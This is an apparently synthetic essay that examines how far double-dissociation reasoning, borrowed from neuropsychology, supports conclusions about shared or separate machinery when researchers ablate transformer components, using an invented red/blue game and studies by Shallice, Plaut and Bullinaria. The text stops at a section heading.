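# Limits of double-dissociation reasoning when ablating neural network components

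## Action prediction, action production and what an ablation measures

In an ablation, a researcher replaces the output of one part of a trained neural network with an uninformative value, runs the network again and measures how its behaviour changes. The method resembles the older practice of studying the brain through its injuries, and researchers who use it have borrowed one of the best-known inferences from that field. When one injury impairs task A but not task B, and a different injury impairs B but not A, neuropsychologists call the pattern a double dissociation. They have often concluded from it that the two tasks rely on separate parts of the brain.

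The same inference is tempting for networks that deal with other agents. A language model that bargains with a customer has to anticipate what the customer will do next, and it also has to settle on its own next move. Call the network's output about what another agent will do next *action prediction*, and its choice of its own next action *action production*. Does the network use the same components for both? (A component is any part that a researcher can ablate, from a whole layer down to a single neuron.)

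There are three possible answers, all of them claims about the intact network. Let P be the set of components that the intact network uses in action prediction and Q the set it uses in action production. If the machinery is fully shared, P and Q are the same set. If it is partly shared, P and Q overlap but are not identical. For instance, the network might compute the state of the game with one set of components and then use different ones depending on whether it is predicting another player's move or producing its own. If the machinery is separate, P and Q have no components in common.

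Engineers have deliberately built systems near both ends of this range. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes two of them. In the first, by He and colleagues, a game-playing agent has an additional network to represent the opponent's policy. In the second, by Raileanu and colleagues, the agent has no separate model and uses its own current policy to infer others' goals. The design of such systems largely determines how much prediction and production share, but when a network has simply learned from text or game records, researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

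### A constructed example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network plays a game of many rounds against one other player. In each round both players pick red or blue at the same moment, and the network scores a point if the picks differ. The other player alternates between red and blue. After some rounds the network receives the record of the game so far and a request either to predict the other player's next pick or to make its own. It answers either request with one word. A prediction is correct if it matches the other player's next pick, and a move is correct if it scores a point.

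If the other player alternates between red and blue and has just picked red, the correct prediction is blue and the winning move is red. A network could find the winning move by predicting blue and taking the opposite, in which case production is prediction plus one more step. But it could also win without predicting anything, by copying the other player's last pick. Either kind of network could answer every request correctly, so accuracy against this opponent would not distinguish them.

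Behavioural evidence does not settle the matter either. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten-round games, including one in which both players gain only by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner who alternated between the options. An inability to predict the partner did not cause this failure, and GPT-4 coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's choice before making its own. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a gap between social prediction and social action.

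That gap is consistent with separate machinery, but also with the other two answers, since the same components may handle the partner's pattern differently when the prompt ends in a different request. The improvement doesn't distinguish between the three answers either. Once the network has written its prediction, the prediction is part of the text it processes next, so it is available for production whether or not production drew on the prediction machinery before.

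Examining a network's internal representations helps somewhat. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) recounts that it learned from 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello, without being given the rules or any indication that there is a board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black, white or empty. The same code therefore serves both players' moves. Shared machinery for predicting and producing actions could look like this, but OthelloGPT does not play a side. It continues transcripts, so every move it outputs is a prediction.

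*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) studied agents that choose actions of their own. A small classifier could tell where other agents were heading from the hidden layers of the network that chose the agent's own actions, and it did numerically better from the first hidden layer than from the raw observations. The information is therefore in a layer through which the agent's own choices pass, but the choices may not depend on it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that an accurate classifier of this kind, called a probe, shows a correlation and does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Showing that the network uses it requires intervening on the network.

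### The parts of a transformer

The network in the constructed example is also a transformer. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. The running sum at each token's position is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, all layers exchange information through it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

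Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An *attention head* takes information from the streams of earlier tokens and adds it to the stream of the current one. In the constructed example, a head might carry the other player's last pick to the end of the prompt, where the answer has to appear. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel. An *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron) follows them. It works on each position separately and consists of many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, a matrix turns the last position's residual stream into one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step converts the logits into probabilities. Only the logits of "red" and "blue" matter in the constructed game, and the larger one decides the answer.

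Since everything enters the stream by addition, each logit is itself a sum. If component c adds the vector o_c to the last position, and u_w is the output matrix's vector for the word w, then

logit(w) = Σ_c o_c · u_w

where the sum also includes the original token vector. (Transformers rescale the stream before this step, so the sum is exact only if one holds the scale fixed.) One can therefore credit each component with its own share of the answer.

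How much sharing a researcher finds depends on the size of these components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the components that matter most for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were common to all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. For single neurons, the overlap was close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks. A claim that two tasks share no heads or blocks is therefore likely to fail whatever the tasks are, so it is more informative to test whether prediction and production share more than two unrelated tasks would. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that individual neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so even a single neuron shared by two tasks may serve a different function in each.

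### What goes in place of the missing output

Ablating a component means replacing its output, because later layers take a vector from it as input and, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes, a transformer has no null value that would stand for "nothing here". Researchers commonly choose among three substitutes. *Zero ablation* uses a vector of zeros, *mean ablation* uses the component's average output over many inputs, and *resample ablation* uses its output on some other input.

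Zero ablation is not neutral. A head that adds nearly the same vector on every input gives the later layers no information about the board position, but those layers have adapted to its presence, and zeroing it may give them a residual stream unlike any they received in training. Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to normal. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete only the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs and leave whatever is constant.

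This complicates a comparison of two tasks. A head in the constructed network might carry only the information about which of the two requests ends the prompt. If the researcher averages its output over prediction prompts alone, the average still carries the information that the prompt is a prediction request, so the ablation will change almost nothing. Averaging over both kinds of prompt removes that information.

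Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a substitute can hurt performance. It can delete information that later computation needed, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. If the substitute comes from a game in which the other player has just picked blue, the network loses "red" and receives "blue", and may then give an answer that would be right for that other game. To estimate how much of the loss comes from spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant substitute that hurts performance least, and counted any loss beyond that as spoofing. They tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences in which two people go to a store, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. For the median component, the loss under the best constant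 was 11.1 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0 percent of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7 percent of the loss under resampling. By this estimate, spoofing causes most of the loss measured by the usual methods.

For small ablations, the choice of substitute matters less under a coarser measure, whether the model's original prediction survives. In *Through the Looking Glass*, this choice changed the survival rate by seven points when the researchers replaced the components they had found necessary. When they kept those components and replaced everything else, the difference was thirty points, with 33 percent of predictions surviving with zeros and 3 percent with resampled values. Dissociation studies mostly replace a few components and keep the rest, but even seven points is a lot if the argument needs a loss to be near zero.

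### Direct and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures of what changes once the substitute is in place. The *total effect* of an ablation is the whole change in the output when later components can respond to the altered stream. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the intact run, so that only the ablated component's own contribution to the logits is missing.

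Suppose the constructed network receives a prediction request whose correct answer is "blue", and its output is the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "red". The researcher ablates a head H, using a substitute that favours neither word. All numbers are invented.

| Contribution to the margin | Intact | H ablated, others held fixed | H ablated, others respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head H | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
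| A later head K | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| A later MLP block M | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Margin for "blue" | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The direct effect is 3.0 − 5.0 = −2.0 and the total effect is 4.6 − 5.0 = −0.4. H supplied two fifths of the intact margin, but ablating it reduces the margin by less than a tenth, because K then contributes more and M subtracts less. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. If the researcher records only whether the answer is correct, the measured effect is zero, because the model still answers "blue".

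A component can also have a large total effect but little or no direct effect. Suppose an early head E does not directly affect the logits, but K contributes its 1.0 only when it receives E's output. Then E has a direct effect of zero and a total effect of −1.0. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in a seven-billion-parameter language model, where ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects.

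An ordinary ablation study reports total effects, which measure how well the damaged network performs with a foreign value in place of H's output. The question about P and Q concerns the undamaged network, in which H did its work and K did not have to compensate. If a newspaper comes out on time while its night editor is ill, somebody else can do the job, but it does not follow that the editor normally does nothing. McGrath and colleagues likewise warn that ranking components by total effect uses a measure that does not fully reflect the structure of the intact computation.

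A component can have a small total effect even though the network uses it, as with H. It can also have a large total effect while carrying no information for the task, if the substitute value disrupts the later layers. Switching to direct effects doesn't solve the problem, because the direct effect of E is zero although the intact network relies on it.

### The table that a dissociation study fills in

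To compare the two tasks, a researcher picks two components (or sets of components), X and Y, and ablates each during both tasks, which gives four numbers. In the constructed example, X and Y might be two heads, and the two tasks would use the same game positions and differ only in the closing request.

| | Action prediction | Action production |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate X | loss of accuracy in naming the other player's pick | loss of accuracy in making the winning pick |
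| Ablate Y | loss of accuracy in naming the other player's pick | loss of accuracy in making the winning pick |

Each loss is the intact network's accuracy minus the ablated network's, so each entry is a total effect. A double dissociation is a table with large losses in two diagonally opposite cells and little or no loss in the other two. Real tables seldom show such a clear pattern. Removing any components reduces a network's capacity, so Li and Subramani measured how much a task depends on its own components by comparing the loss from ablating them with the loss from ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. When they ablated the components that mattered for addition but not for the comparison task, addition lost 95 percent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25 percent.

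## What a double dissociation does and does not license

Suppose a researcher did obtain a clean table, with large losses on one diagonal and none on the other. What would follow about P and Q? Neuropsychologists have debated the same question about their patients since the 1950s, and most of their arguments apply to networks with little change.

### Lashley's rats and Teuber's definition

Double dissociation entered neuropsychology as a reply to doubts about whether functions have specific locations in the brain. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that rats lost a learned brightness discrimination only after injury to the area striata, a visual region of the cortex, whereas destroying any area of equal size abolished a maze habit. Any lesion of more than 15 percent of the cortex seriously disturbed the habit of a complex maze, while lesions of up to 50 percent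 left that of a simpler maze unaffected. On Lashley's view, damage could ruin one task and spare another even though both depended on the same tissue.

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) recounts how Hans-Lukas Teuber took up the problem in 1955. Patients with damage to both temporal lobes have trouble telling things apart by sight. If they can still do so by touch, they show a single dissociation. Teuber argued that this does not establish that the temporal lobes are specifically visual, because sight might merely be more vulnerable to temporal damage than touch, as the complex maze was more vulnerable than the simple one. He asked for a second lesion with the opposite effect. By his definition, a double dissociation requires one patient who performs Task I normally but Task II badly, and another, with a lesion at a different site, who shows the reverse pattern.

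The second patient strengthens the argument in two ways. She can still do Task II, so the area that Task II needs probably does not extend to her lesion. She also fails Task I, so Task I cannot simply be an easier task that survives any brain damage. Teuber thought this was conclusive proof that functions are specific to areas, but by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz was warning that it was logically insufficient.

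### Two patients with opposite memory losses

In the dominant model of memory in the 1960s, information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. After surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM, he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. This was consistent with the model, because long-term memory could depend on everything short-term memory needs plus something else that the surgery had removed.

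KF was harder to explain. After a head injury that damaged his left parietal lobe, he could recall only the first of two digits, yet he was normal at learning new pairs of words. If short-term memory is the only way into long-term memory, nobody should show this pattern. When Elizabeth Warrington suggested that KF did, her colleague Tim Shallice told her it was theoretically impossible. Psychologists then moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

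Together, HM and KF counted against an arrangement in which one task needs everything that the other needs. In the constructed game, the network that predicts the other player's pick and takes the opposite has this arrangement. An ablation that impairs prediction and spares production would count against it, just as KF counted against the old model of memory. The ablation would not show that the two tasks have nothing in common, and HM and KF did not show this for the two kinds of memory either.

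### The inference and its assumptions

Applied to a network, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ablating X impairs action prediction and leaves action production as it was.
2. Ablating Y impairs action production and leaves action prediction as it was.
3. If ablating a component impairs a task, the intact network uses that component in the task.
4. If ablating a component leaves a task as it was, the intact network does not use that component in the task.
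5. Therefore the intact network uses X in prediction but not in production, and Y in production but not in prediction.

A double dissociation does not show that two tasks have separate machinery, even if all four premises are true, though people who cite one often conclude that it does. Suppose the network uses a hundred components in both tasks, X only in prediction, and Y only in production. All four premises hold, yet P and Q overlap almost completely. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, makes the same point with allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts, but neither has separate digestive systems for the two foods.

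The third and fourth premises also need support, which neuropsychologists draw from general assumptions about damaged minds. One is that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the traditional picture as a set of discrete components, each with its own function or type of representation, joined by pathways. Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001) object that the search for dissociations takes this picture for granted. They argue that theorists studying reading disagree about which patients are pure cases, keep adding criteria to exclude the impure ones, and end up with more and more modules. A transformer's architecture does have discrete parts, but a head or an MLP block need not correspond to one function.

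The *subtractivity assumption*, as Max Coltheart calls it, is that damage can delete or impair components of the system but cannot add new ones. Alfonso Caramazza uses the term "transparency" for much the same idea, that the undamaged components go on working as before, so far as the damage allows. As Davies points out, subtractivity allows for compensation. A patient may learn to perform a task by using components she already had in a new way. Her performance then shows what the remaining components can do but not how she did the task before the injury, which is what the fourth premise requires.

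Neuropsychologists also assume *universality*, that all normal people have the same cognitive architecture. Without it, HM and KF could not be evidence about a single system, since they were two people. Copies of one network satisfy universality because they are identical until a researcher ablates X in one and Y in another. The researcher can also measure how the intact network performs, whereas neuropsychologists have to estimate a patient's normal performance from other people. Caramazza also warned against averaging over patients whose injuries may differ, but a researcher can apply exactly the same ablation on ten thousand prompts. These advantages are limited to one network, since a second network with the same design but a different training run may divide functions among its components differently.

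Researchers have to test whether subtractivity holds. An ablation adds no component and changes no other weight, but the argument also depends on the remaining components working as they did before. In the invented example with heads H and K, removing H changed K's input, so K contributed more than it normally does, even though its weights were the same. Real transformers sometimes respond this way. The substitute value may also feed false information to later layers, in which case the ablation has added something.

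### One resource, two opposite dissociations

Teuber worried that a single dissociation might arise because one task is harder than the other. Shallice calls such a case a *resource artefact*. His example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, from which nobody would infer a separate system for rare words. The general idea is that damage reduces the amount of some resource in a system, and that performance on a task never improves as the resource shrinks. Two tasks may use the same system and still respond differently to the same loss.

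A double dissociation seems to exclude this explanation, but Shallice showed in 1988 that it may not. Let r be the fraction of some resource that remains after an ablation. In the constructed game it might be the strength of the signal that carries the record of past picks to the end of the prompt. Scale the scores so that 0 is guessing and 100 is the intact network, and suppose that

prediction score = 100r

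production score = 100 if r is at least 0.6, 500(r − 0.4) if r is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 if r is at most 0.4.

Prediction deteriorates steadily, whereas production tolerates moderate damage and then collapses. Ablating X leaves r at 0.7, and ablating Y leaves it at 0.45.

| Ablation | r | Action prediction | Action production |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| X | 0.70 | 70 | 100 |
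| Y | 0.45 | 45 | 25 |

Ablating X leaves the network better at production than at prediction, and ablating Y does the reverse, even though both ablations deplete the same resource, on which both tasks depend. The performance curves for the two tasks cross where the fraction of the resource remaining, r, is 0.5. The network is therefore better at production when an ablation leaves slightly more than half of the resource, and better at prediction when it leaves slightly less.

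This table does not meet Teuber's definition, because Y also impairs prediction. Researchers often use a weaker standard, though, and compare the two tasks within each patient. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, noted that researchers had given little attention to how to decide whether a dissociation is present, and proposed statistical definitions. These definitions require, among other things, a significant difference between a patient's scores on the two tasks. Both rows of the table could meet that requirement.

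Shallice's remedy is to compare the lesions within each task, reading down the table's columns. A *crossover double dissociation* requires that ablating X leave production better preserved than ablating Y does, and that ablating Y leave prediction better preserved than ablating X does. The table does not show this pattern, since the network with X ablated scores higher on both tasks. Damage to a single resource shared by both tasks cannot produce the pattern, because one ablation must leave at least as much of the resource as the other, and will therefore leave both tasks at least as well preserved.

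Normal performance on the spared task does not fully substitute for a crossover. Suppose scores of 90 or more count as normal. Ablation X leaves prediction at 60 and production at 91, and ablation Y leaves prediction at 98 and production at 89. Each ablation then impairs one task and spares the other, but the production scores differ by only two points, which may be noise. A single resource can explain all four scores if X removes more of it than Y does and production stays near 90 over that range.

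A crossover rules out a single shared resource, but both tasks could still share two resources and rely on them to different degrees. Suppose prediction and production both use modules M1 and M2, but prediction relies more on M1 and production more on M2. Partial damage to M1 may then leave prediction at 40 and production at 90, and partial damage to M2 may do the reverse. Chater imagines two athletes with blisters, one from too much javelin practice and the other from too much shot-putting. Each can still perform the other's event, because the two activities press on different parts of the hand. An observer who could see only the flying javelins and shots might infer that the events depend on separate motor systems, even though both use essentially all of the same one.

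These explanations depend on partial damage, because removing all of M1 should impair both tasks. Complete removal is much easier in a network than in a brain. But researchers remove heads and blocks, and a module may be spread over several of them, so deleting an entire head may damage only part of the module.

### Reversed association

The argument against a single resource assumes that having less of it never improves performance. That assumption can fail in the constructed game, where the winning move repeats the other player's last pick and the correct prediction is the opposite. Suppose that, in both tasks, a head pushes the answer towards the other player's last pick and a later component restrains the push. Ablating the later component makes the push too strong, which harms prediction and leaves production at 100. Ablating the head removes the push, which harms production and leaves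 prediction at 100. A single process therefore produces a clean crossover, because a stronger push helps production and hinders prediction.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, criticised the usual inference because one can posit a single process that mimics either a single or a double dissociation. They proposed looking instead for a *reversed association*. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, define this as scores on two tasks changing in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair, which may share one condition with the first.

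Suppose a single process drives both tasks, and each score responds to it monotonically, that is, without reversing direction. When both scores change, they must then either always move in the same direction or always move in opposite directions. A reversed association contains both kinds of movement, so a single process of this kind cannot produce it.

In the game's clean crossover, each ablation lowers one score and leaves the other at 100, so the two scores never move in the same direction and there is no reversed association. Suppose instead that ablating X leaves prediction at 50 and production at 90, while ablating Y leaves them at 90 and 50. Both scores fall from the intact network to X, but from X to Y prediction rises and production falls. This reversed association rules out the single process that the clean crossover allowed. The small losses in the off-diagonal cells make the result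 informative, although researchers tend to prefer no loss there.

Still, a reversed association shows only that there is more than one process. Kadlec and van Rooij, commenting on Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), showed that if each task responds monotonically to the processes it uses, a reversed association rules out only the single-process model. It is consistent with models in which each task has its own process and with models in which the tasks share one or both processes.

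Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that a reversed association requires the two processes to be functionally independent, meaning that the level of one does not determine that of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample. Suppose one task's score is p₁ + p₂, and the second process falls as the first rises, with p₂ = −p₁². The score is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and falls afterwards. If another task's score rises with p₁ throughout, the two scores show a reversed association, first rising together and then moving in opposite directions. K's compensation for H is a dependence in the same direction, since K contributed more when H contributed less.

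A reversed association rules out all models with dependent processes only under the strictest assumption they considered, that everything rises together. Even then, both tasks could share the same two independent processes. No assumption in their analysis lets a reversed association distinguish separate machinery from shared machinery.

### What lesion data can identify

If the difficulty is specific to double dissociations, a larger collection of lesions might help. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, asked what any method could learn from patients' intact and lost capacities. In his set-up, a scientist sees a series of patients and guesses the normal architecture after each one. She succeeds if she eventually settles permanently on the right architecture, even if she never knows that she has done so.

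Glymour first assumed that all normal people have the same architecture, that damage only deletes parts of it, that a capacity fails if any of its normal pathways is missing, and that every possible lesion eventually occurs. Under these assumptions, a scientist can learn a good deal about the architecture from patients' deficits. For example, two inputs and two outputs make four capacities, and in one possible architecture all four pass through a central module. Deleting the module removes all four capacities, and deleting an input or an output removes two. No lesion removes exactly one, so a patient who has lost only one capacity refutes this architecture.

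If modules have resources, slight damage to the central module may remove only the most demanding of the four capacities, so the same patient no longer refutes anything. Glymour concludes that identifying the architecture from patterns of loss is then hopeless without strong prior knowledge of which capacities demand most from which module. Under these conditions, he says, a double dissociation between capacities A and B supports the claim that one module is involved in A and a distinct module is involved in B, but not that either module is unnecessary for the other capacity.

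Researchers who study networks can make any lesion they want instead of waiting for one to occur, and can weaken a component by degrees to measure how much each task depends on it. But the assumption that a capacity fails when any of its normal pathways is missing is doubtful for networks in which several components carry the same information. Glymour notes that relaxing this assumption makes identification harder.

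Chater gives an example of a double dissociation that arises entirely because people have alternative ways of doing each task. People normally stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. With an injured right hand, they can pick fruit with the left but cannot write. With injured legs, they can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit. This is a double dissociation even though both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand equally.

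The same thing could happen in the constructed game. Suppose the intact network produces its moves by predicting blue and taking the opposite, but also contains a head that can copy the other player's last pick when no prediction arrives. Ablating the predictor would ruin prediction, but the copying head would keep production at 100. The researcher would wrongly conclude that production in the intact network does not use the predictor.

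### Davies's defence

Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not entail separate modules, but he denies that neuropsychologists ever relied on such an entailment. He argues that no theory follows deductively from the data it explains, and that nobody writes papers objecting to reaction-time data on those grounds. Neuropsychologists infer to the best explanation by listing candidate theories and asking which is most probable and which explains most. Models of networks without separate modules have added candidates to the list, which makes the comparison harder but doesn't make the evidence worthless.

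He expresses the effect of a double dissociation, DD, with Bayes' theorem. For a theory T₂ with two routes and a theory T₁ with one,

Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)].

The first ratio on the right measures how strongly the evidence favors two routes over one. Davies illustrates it with a cartoon brain that has two locations. If a single route does everything and is spread over the whole brain, two patients show a double dissociation with probability 0.001. If there are two routes, they are equally likely to be spread over the whole brain or to have a location each. If they are spread out, the probability of a double dissociation is again 0.001. If they have a location each, lesions at different sites produce one with probability 0.1, and lesions at the same site never do. Averaged over these possibilities, the probability under two routes is 0.0255,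 so the ratio is 25.5. If the lesions are also known to be at different sites, as Teuber required, the ratio rises to 50.5.

Location adds support only if the routes are in the same places in both patients. Copies of a network always meet this condition, so on this point the network researcher has stronger evidence than the neuropsychologist.

A researcher can also lose this advantage by searching through many pairs of components. The psychologists who studied HM and KF could not choose the brain damage, but she can try thousands of pairs in a network. Suppose Davies's probabilities applied independently to each of a thousand pairs at different sites. The chance of at least one double dissociation would be about 0.63 with one route and about 0.82 with two, so the ratio of the two-route probability to the one-route probability would fall from 50.5 to about 1.3. If she reports the best pair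 out of a thousand, she therefore has almost no evidence for two routes, unless she had a reason to choose that pair beforehand.

Chater and Davies disagree less than Chater's examples suggest. Chater denies that double dissociation works as a general principle for uncovering cognitive structure, but he allows that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of models cannot reproduce it. He thinks each case should be judged on its merits, which is close to what Davies says neuropsychologists do anyway. Davies seems right that the lack of a deductive guarantee is not a problem peculiar to double dissociations. However, his defence concerns the choice between one route and two, and for P and Q there is a third possibility, partial overlap.

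If the overlapping network has one component that matters only to prediction and another that matters only to production, ablating those two is about as likely to produce a double dissociation as it would be if the machinery were fully separate. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is then close to 1, so the result barely changes the odds. Davies warns that evidence favouring a two-route theory over one competitor need not favour it over the others. For large components, the prior odds favour overlap anyway, since Li and Subramani found that even quite different tasks share many MLP blocks.

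At best, a double dissociation with a crossover supports the conclusion that some part of the network matters more to prediction than to production, and that some other part matters more to production. If the researcher can also show that the remaining parts worked as before and that neither ablation partially damaged a shared module, she can conclude that P and Q are different sets, though they may still share nearly all their members.

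## Double dissociations in networks without separate modules

The counterexamples so far have been analogies and small calculations. In the 1990s several psychologists tested the inference more directly. They trained artificial neural networks to handle two kinds of item, damaged the networks, and found some double dissociations in networks that had no separate part for either kind.

### Concrete and abstract words

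People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". They usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. One patient, PW, read 67 percent of concrete words correctly and 13 percent of abstract words. The only exception recorded as of 1993 was a patient called CAV, who read 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract ones. He failed on "milk" and "tree" but could read "applause" and "evidence". PW did better than CAV on concrete words and worse on abstract ones, so the two patients form a crossover double dissociation.

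Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, reproduced both patterns in a single network. It learned to read aloud 20 pairs of words, each made up of a concrete word and an abstract word that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". Units that represent the letters feed ten intermediate units, which feed 98 semantic units. Each semantic unit stands for a feature of meaning, such as being found in woods or having a duration. A second network of similar design turns the meaning into a pronunciation. Plaut and Shallice gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features and the abstract words 4.7, on the theory that the meaning of an abstract word depends more on its context.

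The semantic units also exchange signals with ten "clean-up" units over several cycles. If the letters produce only roughly the right features, the clean-up units push the pattern towards a meaning the network has learned. Such a meaning is called an *attractor* because nearby patterns settle into it.

Plaut and Shallice damaged the network by removing a random fraction of the connections at one site. They made fifty different lesions at each site and severity. Two of their averages show the opposite deficits.

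| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent of those from the letter units to the intermediate units | 44.2 percent | 21.3 percent |
| 70 percent of those from the semantic units to the clean-up units | 28.4 percent | 42.7 percent |

The two lesions produce a crossover, like the two patients, so the loss of a single shared resource cannot explain the result. But the advantage for abstract words appeared only after severe damage. When Plaut and Shallice removed less than half of the connections to or from the clean-up units, they found no significant difference between abstract and concrete words.

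### Two pathways that every word uses

Every word passes from the letters through the intermediate units to the semantic units and receives some support from the clean-up units, so neither site is a module for one kind of word. Concrete words receive more support because their many features drive the clean-up units strongly. After damage to the direct pathway from the letters, the clean-up units can therefore restore the correct meaning of a concrete word more often than that of an abstract one. After severe damage to the clean-up pathway, most concrete words lose support they depended on, while the direct pathway alone can still produce the correct meanings of many abstract words.

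Plaut and Shallice looked for signs of this in the undamaged network. Most clean-up units settled near 0 or 1 when the network read a concrete word but tended to stay near 0.5 when it read an abstract one, which fits the explanation. If abstract words rely more on the direct pathway, their representations might also be better organised by meaning than those of concrete words before the clean-up units act, but Plaut and Shallice found the opposite.

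Heavier lesions also show that both kinds of word need both pathways. The undamaged network read all 40 words correctly. With 70 percent of the connections from the letters removed, it read 7.4 percent of concrete words and 1.5 percent of abstract words. With 70 percent of the connections from the clean-up units back to the semantic units removed, it read 12.2 percent of concrete words and 21.6 percent of abstract words.

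Plaut (1995) used this work in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* to challenge the assumption that the mind is a collection of modules with one function each. As *Commentary on Thomas* points out, standard neuropsychological reasoning would take the network's double dissociation as evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words. But if P is the set of components the network uses for concrete words and Q is the set it uses for abstract words, both pathways belong to both sets.

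Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts these results but thinks the disagreement with Plaut is largely about the word "module". Jerry Fodor's modules are hard-wired, innate and closed to information from the rest of the mind, while Max Coltheart's need not be any of these. One could reasonably call the direct pathway and the clean-up pathway two modules, since they do different jobs. Bullinaria suggests that researchers might do better to describe their models and avoid the word. The word matters little for prediction and production. Calling components modules doesn't settle whether two tasks share them, and in Plaut's network the two kinds of word use the same components to different degrees.

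### Single units that act as modules

Plaut's network has two pathways with different roles. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a double dissociation could also arise in a network with only one pathway. Their network had eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs. It had to copy a string of eight binary digits, but flip the last three if the first four were all 1 or all 0. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 follow the copying rule and 32 are exceptions.

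Removing one connection between an input and a hidden unit caused errors on 50 percent of the exceptions and 0.4 percent of the regular strings. Removing another caused errors on 41.5 percent of the regular strings and none of the exceptions. Together the two removals give a double dissociation, though Bullinaria and Chater describe the ones they found as quite weak. The network still got at least half of the more affected strings right after each removal. They did not conclude that it had separate mechanisms for the rule and the exceptions. Although it had twice as many hidden units as the task required, a few units and connections had so much influence that losing any of them disrupted the output. None of these performed an identifiable function alone. Shallice had objected to earlier demonstrations because they relied on such influential components, whereas no single neuron in a brain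 is likely to matter that much.

Bullinaria later proposed a way to check for this problem. An output unit adds up contributions from the hidden units, each of which is the hidden unit's activation multiplied by a connection weight. If c_j is the contribution of hidden unit j, its ratio to the total is

C_j = c_j / Σ_k c_k.

When C_j is well below 1 for every unit, the network has to lose many contributions before the output changes much. The ratio can also exceed 1, because contributions may cancel. If one unit contributes 4 and the others together contribute −3, the total is 1 and the first unit's ratio is 4. Removing that unit changes the total to −3, which may reverse the answer.

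Bullinaria trained networks with 30 and with 100 hidden units on the same mixture of regular and irregular items, and compared 10,000 of these ratios from each. Many contributions were much larger than their totals in the network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in the network with 100. When he and Chater enlarged their networks, the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular items. Bullinaria warns that avoiding the artefact takes tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units for the task.

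The single dissociation that remains comes from how networks learn. Practice on "dint" helps a network learn to read "tint", because both words require the same changes to the connections for "-int", while practice on "pint" makes "tint" worse. Regular items therefore support one another during training and end up with stronger outputs. In a large network, removing random units or connections shrinks all the totals by roughly the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer needs a total of at least 2.2, and that a regular item reaches 10 and an irregular one 5. If damage shrinks both to 40 percent, the regular item is still read correctly with a total of 4 but the irregular one fails with 2, and no common factor can produce the opposite result.

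The logit of a word in a transformer is also a sum of contributions, so a researcher can calculate the same ratio for each head and block. For head H in the earlier invented example, the ratio is 0.4. The artefact can still occur in a language model, even though it has far more neurons than Bullinaria's networks, because ablating one head or block removes a great deal at once. The ratio does not capture components that affect the answer only through later ones, such as the early head E.

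### Exceptions in distributed networks

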